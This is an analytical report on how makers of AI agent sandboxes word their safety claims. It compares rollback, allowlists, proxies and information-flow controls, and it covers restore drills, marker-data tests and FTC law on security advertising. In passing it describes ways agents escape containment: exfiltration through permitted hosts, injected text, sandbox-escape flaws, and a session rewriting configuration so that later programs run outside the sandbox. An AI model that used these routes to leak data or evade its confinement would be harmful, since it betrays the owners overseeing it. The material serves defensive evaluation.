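In 6,600 test runs with various settings, APPA's utility, which measures how well agents completed their tasks, ranged from 64.2% to 91%. No attack succeeded in the 1,320 runs with its protection fully in place. Utility of 64.2% is a serious drawback for ordinary office work, though it may be acceptable for an agent that handles medical records. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that existing methods often also add a substantial delay, which makes them less practical for agents that have to respond quickly.

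Other successors try to track data more precisely. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes NeuroTaint, which follows untrusted data through language models and ordinary code, and Agent-Sentry, which checks whether an untrusted source influenced the details of a sensitive tool call. More precise tracking would restrict fewer harmless actions, but a tracker that missed a real influence would let a leak through.

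The guarantees of all these systems depend on correct labels and policies. If an administrator labels the customer table as public, the system will let an agent email it to anyone. FIDES also trusts the user's messages, the model and the descriptions of tools. In the phishing exercise at Anthropic, where an employee pasted in an attacker's prompt, FIDES would have treated the prompt as trustworthy. It could still have blocked the upload if the credentials file had carried a label that excluded outside recipients.

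APPA's guarantee doesn't depend on the model being trustworthy, but it does depend on trusting the people and programs that grant exceptions and the software that removes sensitive details. It doesn't cover tools that malfunction or information that leaks through the timing of the agent's actions.

Neither system promises full noninterference. FIDES aims for explicit secrecy, a weaker property that covers data passing directly from a source to an output. A secret can also leak by affecting which action an agent chooses, as when the scheduling assistant offered a different slot because of a confidential interview. *APPA* describes its guarantee as "authorized-and-audited release". An owner would then know who approved each exception, but the approval could still be a mistake.

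The table sets these controls against the two properties. It assumes that each control works as designed.

| Control | Recoverability | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot or database branch | Restores managed state | None, and it adds another way to read the data |
| Write limit | Keeps files outside the permitted folders intact | Stops the agent from writing secrets to blocked locations |
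| "Read-write-no-delete" | Prevents deletion, but not overwriting | None |
| Read limit | None | Protects everything the agent can't open |
| Credentials outside the sandbox | None, since the agent can still use them | Protects the credential, but not the data it opens |
| Synthetic data in a separate copy | Keeps the agent's changes away from the original | Makes a leak harmless if the copy contains no real records |
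| Allowlist of hosts | Blocks destructive requests to unlisted services | Blocks unlisted destinations, but not strangers' accounts on listed ones |
| Proxy that also checks path, method and account | Can block destructive requests to listed services | Limits which accounts can receive data, but not which data they receive |
| Information-flow control | Can stop untrusted text from triggering a destructive action | Limits which recipients can receive which data, apart from indirect leaks |

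## How to word a safety claim for an agent sandbox

Most agent sandboxes combine several of these controls, and their makers have to summarize them in a title or a short sentence. A buyer who reads only that summary should know whether the product can restore changed data, keep data from outsiders, or both.

### Wordings from Replit, NVIDIA, Anthropic and GitHub

The table compares how four makers describe the protection they offer. OpenShell is NVIDIA's sandbox for agents. A dev container is an isolated environment where a programmer and a coding agent can work on a project.

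| Wording | What the maker can support | What it omits | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit: "The Tech Making AI Agents Safe" | Replit can restore earlier code, files and databases | Whether an agent can leak them | Irreversible changes are the main danger |
| NVIDIA: OpenShell "prevents AI agents from exfiltrating data" | OpenShell blocks destinations that aren't on the list | Leaks through destinations on the list | The operator permits only safe destinations |
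| Anthropic: dev containers "do not prevent" exfiltration by a malicious project | A hostile project may steal whatever the container holds | Leaks by mistake | The user has turned off permission prompts |
| GitHub: limiting internet access "helps manage data exfiltration risks" | A firewall restricts programs that the agent starts from its shell | Leaks through permitted hosts | The customer secures other programs separately |

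Replit used its phrase in the title of Brewster and Chávez's blog article on the snapshot engine. They open by warning that an agent might "drop or alter your database in irreversible ways", and snapshots protect well against that. But the title doesn't name the danger, so someone who sees only the title could assume that snapshots also stop leaks. Replit is clearer about the harm in its documentation, where it promises that "you never have to worry about losing your work". But "never" is too strong for a database whose history Neon typically keeps for up to seven days.

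NVIDIA's wording comes from its page *What is the best way to prevent AI agents from exfiltrating data* (2026), which describes a proxy that blocks unlisted destinations, rules about which programs may use each destination, and limits on which files the agent can read. The page also says an operator can let an agent fetch data from a service while blocking uploads to it. *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, NVIDIA's security manual for OpenShell, is much more cautious. It warns that "each allowed endpoint is a potential data exfiltration path", through which the agent can send files, credentials or its conversation history.

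OpenShell's default settings are less restrictive than its sales page suggests. It applies no rules to individual requests unless the operator adds some, and it logs but still forwards requests that break those rules until the operator switches it to blocking. NVIDIA reasonably recommends starting in this logging mode so that operators can correct bad rules before they disrupt the agent's work. But an operator who never switches to blocking could lose data through an upload despite having a rule against uploads.

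The sales page also promises "a complete record of exfiltration attempts", based on a log of blocked connections. The log would omit the attempts that succeeded, because an upload to a permitted destination isn't blocked.

NVIDIA has made both stronger and weaker claims about the same product, OpenShell. *What is the best way to ensure no AI agent data leaves* (2026) says that OpenShell "ensures" that no agent data leaves a company's network, which can be true only if the company runs its language model internally and permits no outside destinations. On its blog, NVIDIA writes that an agent can't move data out of its sandbox "unless the policy explicitly allows it". That condition makes the claim accurate, but NVIDIA omits it in the next sentence and promises that this prevents exfiltration. NVIDIA's product overview has the best wording, "Network policies allow only approved destinations",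 because a customer can check it.

The warning in Anthropic's *Development containers* is useful because it is specific. It applies when a user runs Claude Code with permission prompts turned off, and it lists Claude Code's own login credentials among the things a malicious project could steal. The page advises users to open only trusted projects, keep login keys out of the container, and monitor Claude's activities, but monitoring is hard during the unattended runs that the same page describes.

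GitHub lists three limits of the firewall for Copilot cloud agent, its coding agent. The firewall covers only programs that the agent starts through its shell tool, not MCP servers or the steps that prepare the agent's machine. It works only inside GitHub's own environment for running such jobs, and a sophisticated attack may bypass it. GitHub concludes that nobody should consider it "a comprehensive security solution". GitHub doesn't mention in the list that an agent could send data to a permitted host, although the default allowlist includes public package registries for 12 programming languages.

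Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com* describes the same firewall more briefly, giving its purpose as "to prevent accidental or malicious exfiltration". It links to GitHub's page, where a careful reader can find the limits. But a customer who copies only Microsoft's sentence into a security review will record the firewall's purpose as if it were a result.

### The parts of a scoped claim

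Security engineers have long had to specify exactly what a product protects. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, requires the maker to write a document called a security target. This document identifies the product and version, the threats the product should counter, and assumptions about where and how people will use it. It also separates what the product must do from what its surroundings must provide. A laboratory then evaluates the product against the security target. The maker can write one that is easy to meet, so a certificate means little to a buyer who hasn't read the security target.

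Engineers who work on safety-critical systems often use another method, called claims, arguments and evidence. The claim is a statement that could be true or false, the evidence might be a set of test results, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Suppose a maker claims that agents are safe on production data, and its evidence is 50 successful restores. To argue that the restores support the claim, the maker would have to write down the false premise that all serious harm is a change to files.

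Together, the two methods suggest eight parts for a scoped claim, which is a safety claim that states its own limits. Several makers already provide some of them:

| Part | What the maker should state | An existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Which files, databases and accounts | Tilde's revert covered files on its own filesystem |
| Property | Recoverability or confidentiality | Replit's documentation promises against losing work |
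| Causes covered | Agent error, injected text or a malicious user | GitHub names unexpected behaviour and malicious instructions |
| Boundary | Which programs and machines | GitHub covers programs started from the agent's shell tool |
| Default settings | What a new installation does | OpenShell logs forbidden requests but forwards them |
| Assumptions | What the customer must do | Anthropic tells users to open only trusted projects |
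| Evidence | Which tests, on which version | Trajectory Labs tried 720 attacks on July 2026 software |
| What remains unprotected | What can still go wrong | OpenShell's permitted destinations can receive any data |

Malicious users are often the hardest to protect against, because they may be able to change the sandbox's limits. By default, a GitHub repository's administrators can add destinations to its allowlist, though the organisation's owners can forbid this. In a dev container, anyone who can edit the project can remove the step that installs the company's policy, so Anthropic suggests delivering the policy from a server instead. A maker who claims protection against malicious users should therefore say who can change the settings.

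Defaults also change between versions. According to an earlier edition of NVIDIA's manual, if the computer couldn't enforce OpenShell's file restrictions, OpenShell would raise a serious warning and keep running without them. According to the current edition, it won't start without a basic set of restrictions but can still skip some that the customer has added. The March sales page had stated without qualification that OpenShell "prevents the agent from reading sensitive files".

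A flaw can also make a claim false for some versions. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) lists OpenShell versions up to 0.0.33 as affected by a flaw that could let an attacker escape the sandbox. NVIDIA's current documentation is for version 0.1.7. A customer can use the version number to check whether a known flaw affects their copy and whether the maker's tests apply to it.

NVIDIA's manual is a good model for the parts of a safety claim that cover settings. For each control, it gives the default, what an operator can change, the risk of relaxing the control and a recommendation. To complete the claim, NVIDIA would need to add the tests that support it.

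### "Without the risk", rewritten as two claims

Katz's slogan for Tilde, "Let AI agents loose on production. Without the risk", covered two controls that needed separate claims. The claim about restoring files could have read:

> For N days after an agent's run, you can return any file on Tilde's filesystem to its state before the run. This does not restore outside services or recall data that has left the sandbox.

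Tilde would have had to fill in N, the number of days it kept old versions. The claim covers both agent error and injected text, because a revert works the same way whatever caused the change. It holds only if someone notices the damage within N days and neither the agent nor a malicious user can delete the saved versions. The maker should also explain what a revert does to changes other people have made to the same files since the run.

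The claim about outgoing data needs different conditions:

> By default, an agent can make only requests whose host, path and method you permit. Through those requests, it can send out any data it can read, including to other customers' accounts on the permitted hosts.

This claim also covers leaks caused by the agent's mistakes or by injected text, since the proxy checks where a request is going and not why the agent sent it. It assumes that all traffic passes through the proxy, that the proxy works correctly, and that only trusted people can edit the list of allowed destinations, since anyone who can add a destination can get around the restriction.

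The second claim describes only how the proxy behaves, not whether data will leak. A maker can check whether its proxy blocks an unlisted host, but not, in advance, whether every customer will choose a list that keeps their data private.

### A "read-only" database agent

Suppose a company advertises its database agent as "read-only and safe for production". Read-only access prevents changes, so the first claim doesn't need to promise a restore:

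> The agent connects to this database as a user with no permission to change data. Its queries cannot add, alter or delete rows.

The database must enforce this limit, because a model told not to write may still do so. The database must also prevent this user from calling stored functions that can write with someone else's permissions. The claim doesn't cover other tools in the same session, and a badly written query could still slow the database down for customers. The owner still needs backups, since other programs and people can delete rows.

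The second claim is about who can see what the agent reads:

> The agent can read the orders and products tables but not the customers table. Query results go to your model provider and to anyone who can read the conversation. Any other tool you connect may send those results further.

A buyer can tell from this wording, but not from "read-only", that the agent will send customers' orders to another company. But if the orders table contains names, addresses or free-text notes about customers, blocking the customers table protects much less than it seems to.

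Even a short description can show a buyer that the limit on network access and the limit on changes are separate. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* describes an agent with "firewalled internet access and read-only access to your repository". According to the same document, the agent can push changes to certain branches, so "read-only" needs some qualification.

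### Restore drills

A restore drill tests whether people can recover the data and how long it takes:

1. Testers record the state of the data, for example with a checksum of every file.
2. They damage it in every way that the claim covers, including through shell commands.
3. Someone who didn't build the tool restores the data from the written instructions.
4. The testers compare the result with the original record and note the time.

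Teams should measure recovery time from when the damage happens until users can work again, which may be well after the restore command finishes. This includes the time people need to find the right copy and the right person. At PocketOS, that search took far longer than the restore itself.

The drill should include the hardest cases in the claim. If the maker promises 30 days of history, testers should restore a version from 30 days ago. If the claim covers a hostile agent, they should check whether the agent's permissions allow it to delete the snapshots. They should also make a legitimate change after the damage, to see whether the restore erases it. The maker can then publish the slowest recovery time along with the typical one.

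### Markers, blocked destinations and permitted services

To test confidentiality, an organisation can plant marker data, meaning invented records with distinctive text that appears nowhere else. If each folder and table has its own marker, a marker found outside shows which one the data came from. The organisation then gives the agent ordinary tasks and tasks that involve injected text, and looks for the markers in outgoing traffic and in places outsiders can read. It should expect to find them in requests to the model provider.

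Finding a marker outside the permitted places proves that data leaked, but finding none is much weaker evidence that nothing leaked, because an agent might summarise a confidential record and disclose the important facts without the distinctive text.

Testers should also check that the sandbox blocks forbidden destinations. The safest way is to try to reach a server they control and see whether anything arrives. The sandbox's log isn't enough, because a logged violation doesn't prove the request was blocked. OpenShell's default setting, for example, would record the violation and let the request through. Testers should repeat the test from every kind of program that runs during a session. A test run only from the shell would miss the fact that GitHub's firewall doesn't cover MCP servers.

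The test also needs a request that the sandbox should allow. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a tool that confines a whole program, starts even if its default settings file is missing, and then blocks all network access. A test made up only of forbidden requests would then pass without checking the customer's allowlist. Anthropic warns users not to take a start without errors as proof that their settings loaded.

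Testing one session may not be enough, because an agent can sometimes change what happens in the next one. Anthropic notes that a session in the runtime with write access to Claude Code's configuration could change it so that programs start outside the sandbox at the next launch. After each run, testers should check which settings have changed, and they should restart the agent before they finish testing.

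The last task is to review every permitted service. The reviewer should find out whether each one accepts uploads, comments or new accounts, and who can read what is submitted. The reviewer can also use a second account, representing a stranger's, to test whether the sandbox distinguishes between customers of the same service. This test would have caught the flaw that let files leave Claude Cowork. Even a short allowlist takes a while to review. On GitHub's allowlist, for example, an entry for a domain also permits all its subdomains, some of which may host other people's content.

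A review also goes out of date. When an OpenShell operator approves a new destination during a run, the approval lasts until someone destroys the sandbox, and a review done before the approval wouldn't include it.

### Why good test results mean less for confidentiality

Suppose a maker carries out 60 restore drills and 60 attempts to reach blocked destinations, and none of them fails. If the tests are independent and typical of real use, the true failure rate in each case is below

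1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

at 95% confidence. The arithmetic is identical, but the result is much more informative about restores.

Testers can check a restore claim by running one procedure and confirming that it returns every file to its recorded state, and the next accident will probably resemble one of their drills. A confidentiality claim is harder to test because it holds only if every possible route for a leak is closed, and testers can try only the routes they think of. Attackers don't pick routes at random, and one who finds a single untested gap can use it every time, so 4.9% isn't an upper limit on that attacker's chance of success.

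Users will usually discover a false claim about undoing an agent's changes sooner than a false claim about preventing leaks. If restores stop working, the owner finds out at the next accident or drill. Leaks often go unnoticed, so the sandbox's maker can mistake a lack of complaints for evidence of safety.

Recovery isn't guaranteed either, because a hostile agent could look for an unusual way to destroy the backups, and ordinary drills might miss it. The owner can reduce that risk by keeping a copy the agent can't reach, which protects against many kinds of damage. No single measure protects confidentiality as broadly, except giving the agent nothing sensitive to read.

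Tests of blocked destinations are good evidence that "the proxy blocks unlisted hosts" but weak evidence that "the sandbox prevents exfiltration". Sandbox makers can make the narrower claim, or support the broader one with other evidence, such as an outside review of the proxy's code or a list of every route they considered. Even the narrower claim can be false, as it may have been for some OpenShell users in August 2026, when CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65092* (2026) listed a flaw that could be used to bypass OpenShell's rules on requests.

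### What US law requires of security claims

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. According to its 2013 staff guide, *.com Disclosures*, an advertisement is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to their decision. Advertisers need evidence for every objective claim, stated or implied, before they publish it. If people could reasonably understand an advertisement in more than one way, the advertiser needs evidence for each meaning.

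This last rule matters for slogans like "Without the risk". A buyer could take that slogan to mean that agents can't cause permanent file loss, or that they can't cause serious harm at all. Restore drills support only the first meaning. A maker might reply that the phrase is too vague to be an objective claim, and it is hard to predict whether a regulator would agree.

The closest precedent concerns updates to Java, Oracle's software platform. FTC (2015) alleged that Oracle told consumers an update would make their systems "safe and secure", although it removed only the most recent earlier version and could leave older versions with known security flaws on the same computer. Oracle's website explained that old versions were dangerous, but not that the update could leave them behind. Like rollback, the update was a real improvement, but the FTC objected to Oracle describing a partial fix as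 a complete one.

Oracle settled, and the FTC later approved the final order, so no court decided whether the wording was illegal. The FTC also alleged that Oracle had known since 2011 that its update process was inadequate. If a toolmaker's manual lists the ways data can leak but its advertisement denies them, the toolmaker would find it hard to claim it didn't know about them.

In December 2025, the FTC took action against Illusory Systems, which ran a service called Nomad for moving cryptocurrency. The FTC alleged that Nomad advertised itself as "security-first" but released poorly tested code, and that hackers then stole $186 million. Customers lost about $100 million even after some of the money was recovered. The FTC brought two charges, one for inadequate security practices and one for misrepresenting them (Federal Register, 2025). The proposed order would forbid further misrepresentation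 and require independent security assessments for ten years. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Blockchain Firm Agrees to Pay Victims of Hack in FTC Settlement* (2025).

The FTC has continued to enforce companies' security promises in 2026. On 5 June, it gave final approval to an order against Illuminate Education, which handles student data, according to National Law Review's *When “We Take Security Seriously” Isn’t Enough* (2026). That case also concerned a gap between what the company promised and how it protected the data.

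The FTC has made false claims about AI a separate focus. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) counts more than a dozen FTC cases in 2025 about exaggerated AI capabilities. Many involved claims made to other businesses. Those claims must meet the same standards as claims made to consumers, which matters for agent sandboxes because their buyers are often companies. A maker can also be liable for giving resellers misleading sales material, even if only the resellers show it to customers.

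Some of these cases concerned very broad claims. The FTC lists settlements with IntelliVision, which had claimed that its facial recognition software was free of gender or racial bias, and with Evolv, over its AI-powered security screening. In 2026, the FTC settled with Air AI over promises about customers' earnings. CFO Dive reports that most of the $18 million judgment was suspended because the company couldn't pay, and that its operators will pay $50,000. DLA Piper (2026) describes a case against CMG in which the proposed order would forbid the company from misrepresenting the features of its marketing services or how it collects voice data.

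None of these cases involved an agent sandbox, so they show how the FTC reasons but don't settle what a toolmaker may claim about rollback. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a "dual approach" in which the FTC now does less about what AI products can do but still acts against companies that make false statements about them. The FTC is therefore more likely to act against a toolmaker for promising that its sandbox prevents leaks than for selling one that permits them.

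### Short slogans and long warnings

A marketing team may object that eight conditions won't fit in a headline. FTC staff partly allow for this in their guide. They prefer that advertisers put important limits in the claim itself, but accept that a very short advertisement may sometimes give those limits on the page it links to. They don't accept limits hidden in the terms of use. If an advertisement would mislead people without a disclosure, and the advertiser can't make that disclosure clear, they advise against running the advertisement.

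A disclosure also can't fix a false claim. If the maker promises no risk in a headline but lists several risks in a paragraph below it, the guide would call for changing the headline.

A narrow claim can be as short as a broad one. Katz's slogan had nine words, and so does this one: "Roll back agents' file changes. Limit where they connect." It is less exciting, but it names both controls without implying that either removes all danger. The conditions can go directly below it, with the full details in the manual. Experienced engineers may well ignore the slogan and read the manual. But the person who approves the purchase may not be an engineer, and colleagues will repeat the slogan when they decide which data to give the agent.

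A warning can also be too general to be useful. Anthropic's warning about dev containers begins with "no system is completely immune to all attacks". This is true of every product, so it can't help a user choose between products or decide what to put in a container. The next sentence, about a malicious project stealing credentials, gives the user a reason to keep sensitive files out.

Sandbox makers can judge a warning by whether it would change what a reader does. GitHub's note that its firewall doesn't cover MCP servers is useful because a team can respond by removing a server or restricting what it can reach. Its note that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall is less helpful because it doesn't describe the attacks or suggest a response. Makers also have to choose which warnings to show first, since people who approve permission prompts without reading them probably won't read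 a page of warnings either. For a sandbox with rollback, the most useful warning is "Undoing a run does not recall data the agent has sent."
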